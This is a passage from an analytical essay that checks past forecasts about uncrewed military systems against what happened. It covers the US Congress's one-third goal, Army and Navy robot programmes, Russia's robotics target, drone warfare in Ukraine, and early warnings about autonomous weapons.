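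The Pentagon later combined the Air Force's and Navy's efforts in one programme, J-UCAS, and then ended it in 2006. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), a post on Military.com, discusses the programme's end alongside the 2010 goal. According to The Vindicator's *Robots take on warrior roles*, the Pentagon's 2006 strategic review called for 45 percent of the Air Force's future long-range bombers to be able to fly without a crew, but gave no date. The Navy continued with an experimental jet, the X-47B, which first flew in February 2011 and never entered service.

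How many aircraft would have met the goal? If M is the number of crewed aircraft and U the number of uncrewed ones, then

U / (M + U) = 1/3, so U = M / 2

In 2000 the Air Force had 21 B-2s and roughly 50 F-117s, so it would have needed about 35 uncrewed aircraft to make up a third of the fleet. By 2010 it had retired the F-117s and lost a B-2 in a crash, which lowered that number to ten, although the law's minimum was still 30. The Air Force had no such uncrewed aircraft, so the shortfall was 100 percent by any of these counts.

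By August 2009 the United States was regularly using armed Predator and Reaper drones for strikes in north-western Pakistan, according to *US military embraces robot 'revolution'* (2009). The Congressional Research Service's 2012 inventory of uncrewed aircraft included 161 Predators and Reapers. Counting them as strike aircraft changes the result completely, but the new result depends on which crewed aircraft they are compared with. The crewed totals below are approximate.

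| Fleet around 2010 | Crewed | Uncrewed | Uncrewed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-2s, without Predators and Reapers | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| B-2s, with Predators and Reapers | 20 | 161 | 89% |
| All Air Force bombers, with Predators and Reapers | 160 | 161 | 50% |
| All Air Force bombers, fighters and attack aircraft, with Predators and Reapers | 2,300 | 161 | 7% |

The first row is the right one for judging the goal, because Congress had asked for aircraft that could operate against strong air defences. A Predator is slow and easy to shoot down, and *Thinking About the U.S. Military's Next Generation UAS Force* (2013) describes the drones the Pentagon had bought since 2001 as intended mainly for "permissive environments", where the enemy has little air defence. Still, anyone who in 2000 expected uncrewed aircraft to carry out many of America's air strikes by 2010 was right.

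### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was the Army's plan to replace much of its heavy armour with lighter crewed and uncrewed vehicles linked by a shared network. A lighter army could reach a distant war sooner. Paul Hoeper, the assistant secretary in charge of buying the Army's weapons, welcomed Warner's idea because a vehicle with nobody inside needs less armour.

In early 2002 the programme's lead contractor asked companies to submit concepts for three ground robots. One was a small scout that a soldier could carry. The second, the one-ton Mule, would carry supplies or do reconnaissance, and the third was a six-ton vehicle with guns and missiles in a turret. The Army wanted to field the first of the new systems as early as 2010.

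The Army also asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether the technology would be ready. The council's committee doubted that it would, and reported that there was no evidence a robot could cross open country at a useful speed in combat. Robots could not reliably detect obstacles, especially ditches and holes, and nobody had tested their off-road vision at night, in bad weather or on unfamiliar ground. A robot also had to identify which bushes it could push through.

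Remote control would have avoided some of these problems but created others. The operator needs a constant video link, which hills and buildings can block, and can usually drive only one robot at a time. The committee expected each vehicle to need four or more people, including maintenance staff, unless the technology improved. It pointed out that even simple uncrewed aircraft had taken more than 40 years to develop, although the sky is much easier to navigate than the ground.

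Congress asked for a progress report in 2006 and another assessment in 2008, according to *Deadline Is Here for 2001 Congressional Mandate to DoD* (2015), a press release from Kairos Autonomi, which sells kits for converting vehicles to run without a driver. *Senators Love Robots* (2006) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill that year would have required the Pentagon to certify that an uncrewed system could not do the job before it developed a new crewed one.

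By then the estimated cost of Future Combat Systems had reached $127 billion. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled its crewed vehicles, arguing that their light armour did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Pentagon broke up the rest of the programme. Some of the robots survived for a while, but in July 2011 the Army ended work on the last large one, a vehicle for dealing with roadside bombs. It had compared the vehicle's self-driving system with others and decided that progress "did not warrant continued investment", according to the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap Addendum* (2012).

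The office that published this addendum bought ground robots for the Army and the Marines. It described itself there as "poised to be the lead" in achieving the one-third goal, and it widened the goal to all ground systems. This was three years before the deadline and a year after the office had lost its last large vehicle from Future Combat Systems.

### Thousands of robots, but no combat vehicles

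Meanwhile the armed forces were buying large numbers of ground robots for bomb disposal, which Warner's plan had not covered. Roadside bombs caused more than 70 percent of American casualties in Iraq, according to the Heritage Foundation. Small tracked robots such as the PackBot and the TALON let technicians examine and disarm suspicious objects from a safe distance. By 2010 about 8,000 ground robots of various kinds had gone to Iraq and Afghanistan.

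The services bought many of the robots quickly with war funding outside the normal budget. When the wars wound down, the robots had no permanent funding, and in March 2012 the Army had to issue an order to keep some of them. The closest thing to a large uncrewed vehicle in the project office's plans was the M160, a remote-controlled machine for clearing mines.

On April 21, 2015, the Army's head of acquisition, Heidi Shyu, confirmed that the ground goal would be missed by a wide margin. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* reported that she called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. Robots had been useful for particular jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs. A month earlier, Lieutenant General Michael Williamson had described the Army's combat vehicle plans to Congress. His opening statement, printed in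 the House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2016 Ground Force Modernization and Rotorcraft Modernization Programs* (2015), covers upgrades to the Abrams tank, the Bradley infantry vehicle and the Stryker, an eight-wheeled troop carrier, but mentions no uncrewed combat vehicle.

The size of the shortfall again depends on what counts. The legal definition gives no meaningful figure, because Future Combat Systems never delivered a crewed vehicle to a combat unit, and its only ground vehicle to reach the brigades was the small scout robot. The fleet was 100 percent uncrewed if the scout counts as a combat vehicle, and there was no fleet if it doesn't.

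The Army had very roughly 10,000 Abrams tanks, Bradleys and Strykers in service. To make a third of a fleet that size uncrewed, it would have had to replace about 3,300 of them with robots, but it had replaced none.

Including the bomb-disposal robots would reverse the result, as including the Predators did for aircraft:

8,000 / (10,000 + 8,000) ≈ 0.44, or 44 percent

But a PackBot is light enough for a soldier to carry and cannot do the work of a tank. The calculation mostly shows that the uncrewed share of "all ground systems" would be a poor measure of how the Army fights.

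### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army tried again with the Robotic Combat Vehicle. Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes the original 2019 plan for three versions. The light version would weigh up to 10 tons and be cheap enough to lose in battle. The medium version would weigh 10 to 20 tons and be harder to destroy. The heavy version would weigh 20 to 30 tons and be able to defeat any known armoured vehicle. The robots would scout ahead and guard the flanks, and soldiers in nearby crewed vehicles would control them, at least at first.

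The Army scaled back the plan before fielding any of the vehicles. In 2023 it postponed the medium version to concentrate on the light one, and in 2024 it settled on a single chassis. Four companies built prototypes. The first unit was to receive its vehicles in fiscal year 2028, 13 years after Congress's 2015 deadline.

Driving off-road was still the main technical problem. After a test of self-driving software in June 2024, an Army official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think" on off-road autonomy. Soldiers had to step in often. The National Research Council had identified the same weakness 22 years earlier. Waymo was by then carrying paying passengers through San Francisco without a driver, but its cars could rely on mapped streets, lane markings and traffic rules, and they did not have to operate under fire.

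In March 2025 the trade press reported that Textron's Ripsaw M3 had won the competition. Weeks later the Army decided to stop the programme, as *Is the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle Program Dead?* (2025) recounts. Each vehicle would have cost almost $3 million, a lot for a machine the Army expected to lose in combat. Officials also didn't want to depend on one supplier. They said the Army still needed robotic combat vehicles but wanted the robots and software to come from several companies.

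The Army had no replacement ready. In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service thought the Army was moving in a different and cheaper direction rather than giving up on ground robots, but considered its future approach unclear. The Pentagon's new priorities that spring favoured long-range missiles and defences against drones. Even if the Army had kept to its schedule, no unit would have had a Robotic Combat Vehicle by December 2026.

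### Whether anyone believed the dates

The missed target was a forecasting error only for people who expected the armed forces to meet it, and Warner may not have expected that. In March 2000 he conceded that the dates "are a challenge", but said it was time somebody laid down markers. He compared his proposal to firing a shotgun "into the heavens to get somebody's attention".

The money Congress provided also suggests that the dates were meant mainly as encouragement. Warner's committee proposed an extra $246.3 million in May 2000 (Senate Armed Services Committee press release, 2000). The final bill added $146 million (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Senate and House Complete Conference on National Defense Authorization Bill*, 2000), about 0.05 percent of the $309.9 billion it authorised for defence. That was very little for a change on this scale, but it doesn't prove that Congress was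 insincere, because the sum was only for the first year and paid for development rather than production.

*Senators Love Robots* puts it more bluntly: "Nobody expected it to happen, literally." The post, written six years later, gives no evidence for this. At least three people with relevant experience had forecast in 2000 that the technology would be ready, and their forecasts can be scored.

Hoeper told Government Executive that developing uncrewed ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem. He expected difficulty later, when officers had to work out how to use them well. Instead, soldiers quickly found a use for small robots, while engineers could not make the large ones work well enough to field.

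Philip Condit, the head of Boeing, thought uncrewed bombers and tanks would be fairly easy to develop and test, and that the hard part would be paying to produce them alongside three new crewed fighters. Shyu's explanation in 2015 included cost, as Condit had predicted, but also the technical difficulty he had played down.

Kent Kresa, head of the defence company Northrop Grumman, was the most confident of the three. In an article that Warner had reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Unmanned Combat Vehicle Initiative* (2000), he called the goals "reasonable aspirations" and said the question was less whether the country could meet them than whether it wanted to. Much of his evidence concerned air warfare, such as a four-day campaign against Iraq in 1998 in which cruise missiles carried out 72 percent of the strikes. His optimism was more justified for aircraft, since his company's X-47B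 landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013, three years after the first deadline, although this was only a demonstration and no fleet had been deployed. If he also meant that ground vehicles could fight alongside tanks, his forecast was at least eleven years too early.

Kresa and Condit ran companies that stood to sell the machines, and Hoeper worked for the Army, which wanted money for its new programme. The National Research Council's committee had less at stake, and its forecast was much better. It also expected that field robots would not come close to needing just one soldier each until after 2025. The Army's plans for the Robotic Combat Vehicle were consistent with that, since the Army only hoped that one operator would eventually control several vehicles.

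By 2006 it was hard to find a Pentagon plan that depended on the dates. The strategic review had dropped the date for bombers, and the Department of Defense's 2007–2032 roadmap for uncrewed systems set broad goals of its own but left the measures of success to later editions. People with something to gain from the 2015 date kept citing it the longest. The joint project office cited it in 2012 while arguing for its own role, and Kairos Autonomi cited it in June 2015, when its chief executive insisted that the technology "exists today". *Military Robotics Overview*, an undated set of slides from another company, Robotic Technology Inc., gives the date as a reason for building robots and presents it as a congressional mandate covering all combat vehicles.

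## Plans of 2011 to 2016 to replace soldiers and pilots with robots

Congress had set the armed forces a one-third goal for uncrewed systems. Between 2011 and 2016, military leaders also made their own statements about how soon machines would replace soldiers and pilots. An American general talked of robots replacing a quarter of a brigade, and Russia aimed to make 30 percent of its combat power robotic by 2025. The US Navy secretary expected the F-35 to be the Navy's last crewed strike fighter, and the Pentagon published 25-year plans with dated milestones. Little of this happened as described. But in Ukraine, uncrewed machines, mostly cheap drones that people fly by remote control, have changed warfare faster than any of these plans suggested.

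### A brigade of 3,000 soldiers

General Robert Cone ran the US Army command responsible for training and for planning the future force. At a conference on January 15, 2014, he said that the Army was "considering the feasibility" of shrinking the brigade combat team, its basic fighting unit, from about 4,000 soldiers to 3,000, according to Roll Call's *U.S. Military to Replace Soldiers with Robots?* (2014). Robots and other uncrewed machines would make up for the missing soldiers. He reasoned that people were the Army's "major cost", that the Navy had run ships with smaller crews, and that 3,000 was "probably enough to get by", according to The Washington Times (2014).

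Cone was describing a study. None of these accounts quotes him giving a date, but journalists supplied several. VOA reported that brigades might shrink by the end of the following year, while the Popular Science headline *Robots May Replace One-Fourth Of U.S. Combat Soldiers By 2030, Says General* put the change 16 years away. The later date seems to come from another general, Keith Walker, who had spoken that month of fundamentally changing the force in the "deep future", around 2030 or 2040. The Washington Times points out that Walker did not mention robots.

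The budget gave little support to either date. *Shrinking Army Studies Buying Robots to Replace Soldiers* (2014) reports that the Pentagon asked for $4.1 billion for uncrewed systems that year, of which $13 million, or 0.3 percent, was for ground robots.

The Army was already cutting the number of brigades and adding a battalion to most of those it kept, so a typical brigade at first grew to well above 4,000 soldiers. Since 2024 the Army has been turning infantry brigades into lighter "mobile" brigades of roughly 2,000, fewer than Cone proposed. Robots are not the main reason for the reduction. The Army moved artillery, engineers and other supporting troops from the brigade to the division above it, so many of the soldiers taken out of brigades now serve there.

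The Army as a whole also shrank less than its leaders expected. In 2014 they planned for 420,000 active soldiers by 2019, but the Army had about 480,000 that year.

AFCEA's *Army of Robots* quotes a speech in which Christine Wormuth, who led the Army from 2021 to January 2025, said the Army had "this year" begun fielding its first robots outside bomb disposal. That was at least seven years after Cone's remarks. The robots did not necessarily save labour. The U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* reports that in some cases the Army needed two soldiers for each robot, though it wanted one soldier to control many.

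By 2025 the Army's aim had become more modest. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of its soldiers* (2025) reports that General James Rainey, then in charge of planning the Army's future, wanted robots to enter buildings first and clear obstacles with explosives. He did not expect them to replace soldiers everywhere.

In January 2014, Colonel Chris Cross, the head of science and technology at the US Army's planning centre, found it hard to imagine fighting in 2035 without "some type of unmanned combat platform" (Vergun, 2014, *Smarter robots likely in Army's future, planners say*). It is too early to judge that forecast. Cross also expected that robots could take over supply convoys "fairly quickly". The US Army has no robot convoys in regular service, but Ukraine now moves supplies with thousands of small robots.

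### Russia's 30 percent

Russia aimed to have "remotely-controlled and robotic platforms" make up about 30 percent of its combat power by 2025, under a research programme approved by its Military Industrial Committee, according to The Dragon's Tales' *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016), a blog's copy of a news report. This was a target, but a military robotics official named Popov spoke as if he expected success. He said that several new robots would enter service in the next few years and that the programme would be complete by 2025, according to Al Defaiya's *Russian Army to Receive Next Generation Robots by 2025* (2016).

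Nobody defined the 30 percent precisely enough to measure it. "Combat power" could mean the number of machines, their cost or the damage they do. "Robot" was just as vague. *Russian Robotics*, a study of Russian military writing, notes that people used the word for anything from a radio-controlled toy car to a smart missile. One group of Russian authors wanted to reserve it for systems that have artificial intelligence and are highly independent of people.

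According to Chatham House, the Russian defence ministry wanted ground robots to save soldiers' lives and make operations more effective. The best-known Russian model was the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle of about ten tons with a cannon and anti-tank missiles. In 2018, military researchers reported that during trials in Syria, operators had lost contact with the vehicle 17 times for about a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. They could control it reliably only from a few hundred metres away, instead of several kilometres, and it could not fire accurately on the move.

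Russia adopted the Uran-9 anyway, but there is no confirmed case of its use in combat in Ukraine. In March 2024 Russian troops sent several smaller tracked robots with grenade launchers into an attack near Avdiivka, and Ukrainian drones destroyed them. The American Foreign Policy Council had warned that heavy machine guns, mines and rocket-propelled grenades could disable such vehicles by hitting their sensors, engines or tracks. It also said that real autonomy was proving hard to achieve, so Russia was giving priority to remote control.

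Russia's production plans for 2025 show how far its army still relied on crews. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's intelligence reveals Russia's plans for missile and fighter jet output* (2025) gives Ukrainian intelligence figures for new equipment: almost 250 tanks, about 1,100 armoured carriers, 365 artillery systems and 57 combat aircraft. For robots to make up 30 percent of the new armoured vehicles, Russia would have had to build R of them, where

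R / (1,350 + R) = 0.3, so R ≈ 580

Nothing suggests that it built armed robots of that size in anything like that number.

Russia easily passed 30 percent if drones count. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that the armed forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, which is over 99 percent of all new machines if each drone counts as one. He still complained of a shortage at the front and ordered faster work on robotic platforms, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The poor state of russia's military-industrial complex will not stop the war* (2025). In September 2025 his defence minister, Andrei Belousov, linked "up to 80 percent of fire missions" to uncrewed systems, according to China Daily (2025).

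Russia fell far short of its target for robotic fighting vehicles but probably exceeded its target for the share of fighting that involves a remotely controlled machine. The second result came partly from weapons Russia was already developing. In 2021 the state company Rostec announced that it had tested two expendable attack drones, the Kub and the Lancet, in Syria, and Russia has since used the Lancet widely in Ukraine.

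### The last crewed strike fighter

On April 15, 2015, Navy Secretary Ray Mabus told a conference outside Washington that the F-35 ought to be the Navy Department's last crewed strike fighter, and that it "almost certainly will be". His forecast covered the Navy and the Marines but not the Air Force, and was narrower than headlines such as Fox News' *Navy secretary says future Navy fighter planes will be unmanned* implied. According to Navy Times' *SECNAV* (2015), Mabus still expected people to fly in dogfights, with uncrewed aircraft taking over strike missions. The Dragon's Tales (2015) reported that he repeated the forecast later that month after pilots criticised it.

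The Navy's leaders did not all agree. Its senior admiral, Jonathan Greenert, had said a few months earlier that the next carrier fighter, the F/A-XX, would be "optionally manned", according to the Atlantic Council. The Air Force rejected the idea outright. Its chief of staff, Mark Welsh, valued the human brain as a sensor that quickly takes in a changing situation, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force Begs To Differ With Mabus* (2015), Lieutenant General Stephen Hoog argued that machines were still limited in making decisions, identifying targets and understanding context. In Forbes' *Will The F-35 Be The Last Manned Fighter Jet?* (2015), an analyst agreed with Mabus, arguing that air combat had changed and that physics, physiology and cost all favoured aircraft without pilots.

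Mabus's forecast relied on UCLASS, a planned carrier-based drone for both surveillance and strikes. The Navy expected to award the contract in early 2017, but in 2016 it turned the project into the MQ-25, a tanker that refuels other aircraft. Boeing won that contract in 2018. The MQ-25 is the first uncrewed jet that the Navy plans to operate regularly from carriers, and it will extend the range of crewed fighters.

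The American military has continued to order crewed fighters. The Navy bought its last batch of Super Hornets, an older crewed strike fighter, in 2024, although Mabus was presumably thinking of new designs. In March 2025 the Air Force chose Boeing to build a new crewed fighter, the F-47, of which it wants at least 185. That September the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin agreed on up to 296 more F-35s for American and foreign forces.

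The Navy has also been developing the F/A-XX as a crewed aircraft for years, though at the end of 2025 it had not announced who would build it. Mabus set no deadline, so his forecast becomes false only when the Navy buys a crewed successor to the F-35.

He was more accurate about the growing role of uncrewed jets. The Air Force intends to buy about 1,000 "collaborative combat aircraft" to carry weapons or sensors for crewed fighters, flying alongside their pilots rather than replacing them. Two prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in August and October 2025. If the Air Force carries out both plans, it will have about five of these aircraft for every F-47.

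### The Pentagon's roadmaps

The U.S. Department of Defense published a plan for uncrewed systems about every two years. Its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) set out a vision of "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making". One reason was labour, since the Air Force needed 1,750 pilots, or 27 per patrol, to keep 65 drone patrols in the air around the clock. The next edition, *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), urged the services to "take the 'man' out of unmanned".

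Both documents consist mostly of aims and technical goals, and few of their entries are clear enough to check. These four are among the clearest:

| Edition | Milestone | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Apache helicopters whose crews can steer a drone and its camera | 2012 | Met about a year late |
| 2011 | An uncrewed "wingman" for crewed aircraft | Around 2025 | Prototypes flew in 2025 |
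| 2013 | Drones integrated into US civilian airspace | 2015 | Missed |
| 2013 | Strike drones flying from an aircraft carrier | 2020 | Did not happen |

The Apache plan was the easiest of these because it needed only a data link and a new display, and people still made all the decisions. By January 2014 the Army had paired Apaches with drones in Afghanistan, Vergun reports. Congress had required the Federal Aviation Administration to meet the airspace date. The agency's first general rules for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016 and normally require the operator to keep the aircraft in sight.

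The carrier drones come from a fictional story about a crisis in 2020, in which an F-35 leads a group of uncrewed aircraft in an attack on a convoy. The Department of Defense offered the story as an illustration of what might be possible, so it is unfair to score it as a forecast. It does show that officials had in mind a small number of advanced drones working with crewed jets.

The roadmaps also overestimated funding. In 2011 the department planned to spend $7.4 billion on uncrewed systems in fiscal year 2014, but it ended up requesting $4.1 billion, 44 percent less. Dyke Weatherington, who directed the office for uncrewed warfare, admitted that two years earlier officials had not understood how steep the decline would be.

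The second edition forecast that spending on drones would fall again after 2015. The U.S. Department of Defense wrote that, with less money, new development would probably focus on "smaller numbers of higher end platforms" that could survive against strong air defences. The same document also described the opposite approach, a fleet of "low-cost, disposable platforms" that would survive by sheer numbers. This approach was later used in Ukraine, but the department had not planned for it.

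### Drones by the million

The typical drone of the war in Ukraine is a small quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot wears goggles that show the camera's view and steers the drone into a soldier, trench or vehicle, usually within 20 kilometres. These first-person-view (FPV) drones cost around $500 and contain mostly commercial parts. A person chooses the target and flies the drone, although some newer models can steer themselves over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link.

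When Ukraine began to run short of artillery shells in late 2023, drones became a substitute. President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that December that the country would make a million of them in 2024. Officials later reported more than two million, so this forecast was too low by at least half. In March 2025 the defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year:

4.5 million / 365 ≈ 12,300 a day

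The hand-launched Raven was the most numerous American drone at the time of the Pentagon's roadmap. The US armed forces owned 7,332 of them, according to AIN's *Pentagon Issues 25-Year Unmanned Systems Roadmap* (2014). At its planned rate, Ukraine would buy more drones than that in one day.

Estimates of the losses the drones cause are roughly similar, but they measure different kinds of loss. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, attributes up to 70 percent of losses of weapons and equipment to drones, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*. Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the *New York Times* in March 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated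 in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

None of these figures comes from an audited count. Syrskyi and Kostenko speak for a country that wants money for drones, and the RUSI researchers relied largely on interviews with Ukrainian forces. Drones film their own attacks, so their hits are easier to document than artillery hits. They also often finish off vehicles that mines or artillery have already stopped. Even if the true share were only half, it would be far more than anyone had forecast for machines of this size.

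Watling and Reynolds also reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, because of jamming, weather, faults or pilots' mistakes. If each drone costs c and hits with probability p, the average cost of a hit is c / p. At $500 and a success rate of 30 percent, that is

$500 / 0.3 ≈ $1,700

If it takes five hits to destroy a tank, the attacker uses about 17 drones, worth $8,300 in total, while a modern tank costs several million dollars. The drones can therefore be very good value even though most of them fail, which helps explain why both armies need millions of them.

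### Robots that carry supplies

The drones also created a need for ground robots, because they can now spot and hit trucks and armoured carriers so easily that crews often can't drive the last several kilometres to the front. Ukrainian units began using small tracked or wheeled robots to bring ammunition, food and water forward and carry wounded soldiers back.

In April 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would sign contracts for 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). That was more than double the total for 2025, and about three times as many robots as the United States had sent to Iraq and Afghanistan by 2010. Fedorov also said the army had carried out more than 9,000 missions with ground robots in March, or about 290 a day, along a front more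 than 1,000 kilometres long.

His next aim is for robots to do all frontline supply work. Ukraine was probably still a long way from that in the spring. Robots were running 290 missions a day, fewer than one for every three kilometres of front, and a small robot carries perhaps a few hundred kilograms. The robots under contract may not all be delivered, but the ministry had already begun signing contracts for 2027 so that manufacturers could plan ahead, which suggests that it regards the robots as more than an experiment.

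Some Ukrainian robots carry machine guns or explosives. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present. Ukraine's ground robots still make far fewer attacks than supply trips.

These machines succeeded without having to drive themselves off-road, the problem that held up the US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle. Operators in shelters steer most of them by video. If one gets stuck or hits a mine, nobody dies, and the unit loses a machine that costs about as much as a car.

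### Replicator

The United States eventually tried to buy expendable machines in large numbers. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator programme and promised to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025. They were meant to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. This target also became a forecast when Hicks later said that the programme was on track.

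By the deadline the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems, less than half its target even if "multiple thousands" meant only 2,000. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, others were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity, and the Pentagon had struggled to find software to control many drones of different makes at once. Defence officials moved the work to a new group within Special Operations Command.

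Replicator had about $1 billion over two years, enough to buy two million FPV drones at Ukrainian prices. The comparison is a little unfair, because a drone with a range of 20 kilometres is of little use in the Pacific, where American forces might have to cross hundreds of kilometres of sea. Drones with a longer range are bigger and more expensive, and American law restricts the use of Chinese parts, which keep Ukrainian drones cheap. But the programme had to create an industry from almost nothing, because for two decades the Pentagon had mostly bought drones in small numbers at high prices.

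### Why the growth came in small machines

Cone, Mabus and the Russian planners all started from existing brigades, tanks and fighters, and imagined a robot in place of each person or vehicle. A robot that replaces a tank has to do nearly everything a tank does, so it costs almost as much. The Robotic Combat Vehicle would have cost nearly $3 million, the price of about 6,000 FPV drones. An army that has only a few such machines can't risk losing them, so it needs them to be reliable, well protected and able to operate alone when the radio link fails. Machines like that take years to develop.

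Small drones avoid most of these requirements because little is lost when one fails. Each does one narrow job, and a person makes the judgements that the software can't. Manufacturers can also change the design within weeks when the enemy finds a way to jam the drones.

This approach uses the labour that Cone had hoped to save. If a brigade bought 500 robots to do the work of 1,000 soldiers, it would need 1,000 operators at two soldiers per robot, the highest ratio the Army has reported, and would save nobody. If one person could control five robots, it would need only 100 operators and would save 900 soldiers. Ukraine and Russia have so far stayed nearer the first case. An FPV team usually has a pilot and one or more helpers, and flies one drone at a time. Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2024, and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports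 that Russia is forming drone units in every branch of its military.

The machines have changed where people are positioned. A driver in a shelter several kilometres back runs much less risk than one in a truck, although both armies now treat drone operators as priority targets. Infantry still have to hold the ground, usually in smaller groups that are further apart.

The older expectation persists. In July 2024 Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that robots and other smart machines would make up as much as a third of the US military within 10 to 15 years, and that the number of human troops would "probably be reduced", according to Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024). Congress chose the same fraction in 2000, but Milley's forecast is for 2034 to 2039. He did not say a third of what. If he meant a third of all machines,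 a single large order of small drones would fulfill that part of the prediction, but reducing troop numbers would require each operator to control many machines at once.

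## Warnings of 2012 to 2016 about autonomous weapons

Between 2012 and 2016, campaigners, a UN investigator and thousands of AI researchers warned of weapons that would choose their own targets. They wanted governments to ban or pause such weapons, but they also made forecasts about them. Engineers have since built machines much like those in the warnings, and sooner than the longest forecast. The forecasts of how armies, terrorists and dictators would use them have mostly not come true, at least in any case outsiders have confirmed. People steer most of the drones that have changed the war in Ukraine.

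### What the warnings forecast

The public campaign began with Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. Its best-known forecast, which it attributes to "some military and robotics experts", is that fully autonomous weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years, or between 2032 and 2042. The report also cites a 2011 estimate by the British defence ministry that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025.

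Human Rights Watch also forecast that such machines would never be able to obey the laws of war. A soldier who saw a frightened mother running after two children with toy guns might understand that nobody meant any harm, while a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals. The organisation thought no technical improvement could close this gap.

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, wrote that it was "almost impossible" to say how close autonomous weapons were. Governments said they had no plans to use autonomous weapons, but Heyns noted that they had also used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance before arming them. He expected the first autonomous weapons to do narrow tasks alongside soldiers. He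 thought states would want them for targeted killing and for operations in which the enemy had cut the radio link, and that the weapons would probably spread to other states and armed groups. In 2014, according to ICLA's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*, he said he might have underestimated how soon police forces would have them too.

The boldest forecasts came in July 2015, in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). Its signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and thousands of AI and robotics researchers. They wrote that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". If any major military power pushed ahead, they warned, an arms race was "virtually inevitable", and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant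 power to mass-produce. Black markets, terrorists and dictators would then get them, which was "only a matter of time". The signatories thought the weapons ideal for assassinations and for killing people from a particular ethnic group.

"Years, not decades" suggests about ten years and allows at most twenty, so the latest fair deadline for feasibility is 2035. The forecasts about arms races and terrorists have no deadline. They also assumed there would be no ban, and there still isn't one.

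### Replies at the time

Many opponents of a ban accepted that autonomous weapons were coming. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought they might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a machine feels no fear or anger and need not protect itself. Human Rights Watch describes the "ethical governor" he proposed, a program that would check every attack in two steps. It would first block any attack that the machine's orders did not require or that broke a fixed rule, such as the ban on targeting civilians. It would then weigh the likely harm to civilians against the target's military value, and allow the machine to fire only if the attack passed that test too. Arkin conceded that it was too early to know whether this would work.

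Michael Schmitt, a lawyer at the US Naval War College, objected that Human Rights Watch had confused weapons that could be used unlawfully with weapons that are unlawful in themselves. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, leaving no clear line that a treaty could set. They preferred that states develop standards gradually. Heyns, who wanted a pause, agreed that "bright lines are difficult to find", since the same robot can defuse a bomb or carry a gun.

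The day after the open letter appeared, the technology journalist Evan Ackerman replied in *IEEE Spectrum* that no ban could keep such cheap and widely useful technology from people who wanted to misuse it. He therefore agreed with the signatories that the weapons would spread but thought the ban they wanted would be useless.

Others doubted the technology. Pentagon officials said in late 2012 that it could be years from reality, according to *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013). Human Rights Watch reported that many experts thought weapons with human-level intelligence were impossible. It was reasonable to doubt that a machine could tell a fighter from a frightened civilian, but that was a poor reason to expect no autonomous weapons, because a drone can find a tank without understanding what people intend.

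### Which weapons count

Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first national policy on autonomous weapons. Its broad definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reprinted, covers any weapon that picks and attacks its own targets once activated.

By that definition, autonomous weapons were decades old. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is a small drone with a warhead. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The Harpy circles there, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar that it detects. The crew doesn't choose or approve the particular radar. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre classes weapons of this kind as fully autonomous. He contrasts them with homing missiles, which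 people aim at a known target and which have only a short flight to find it.

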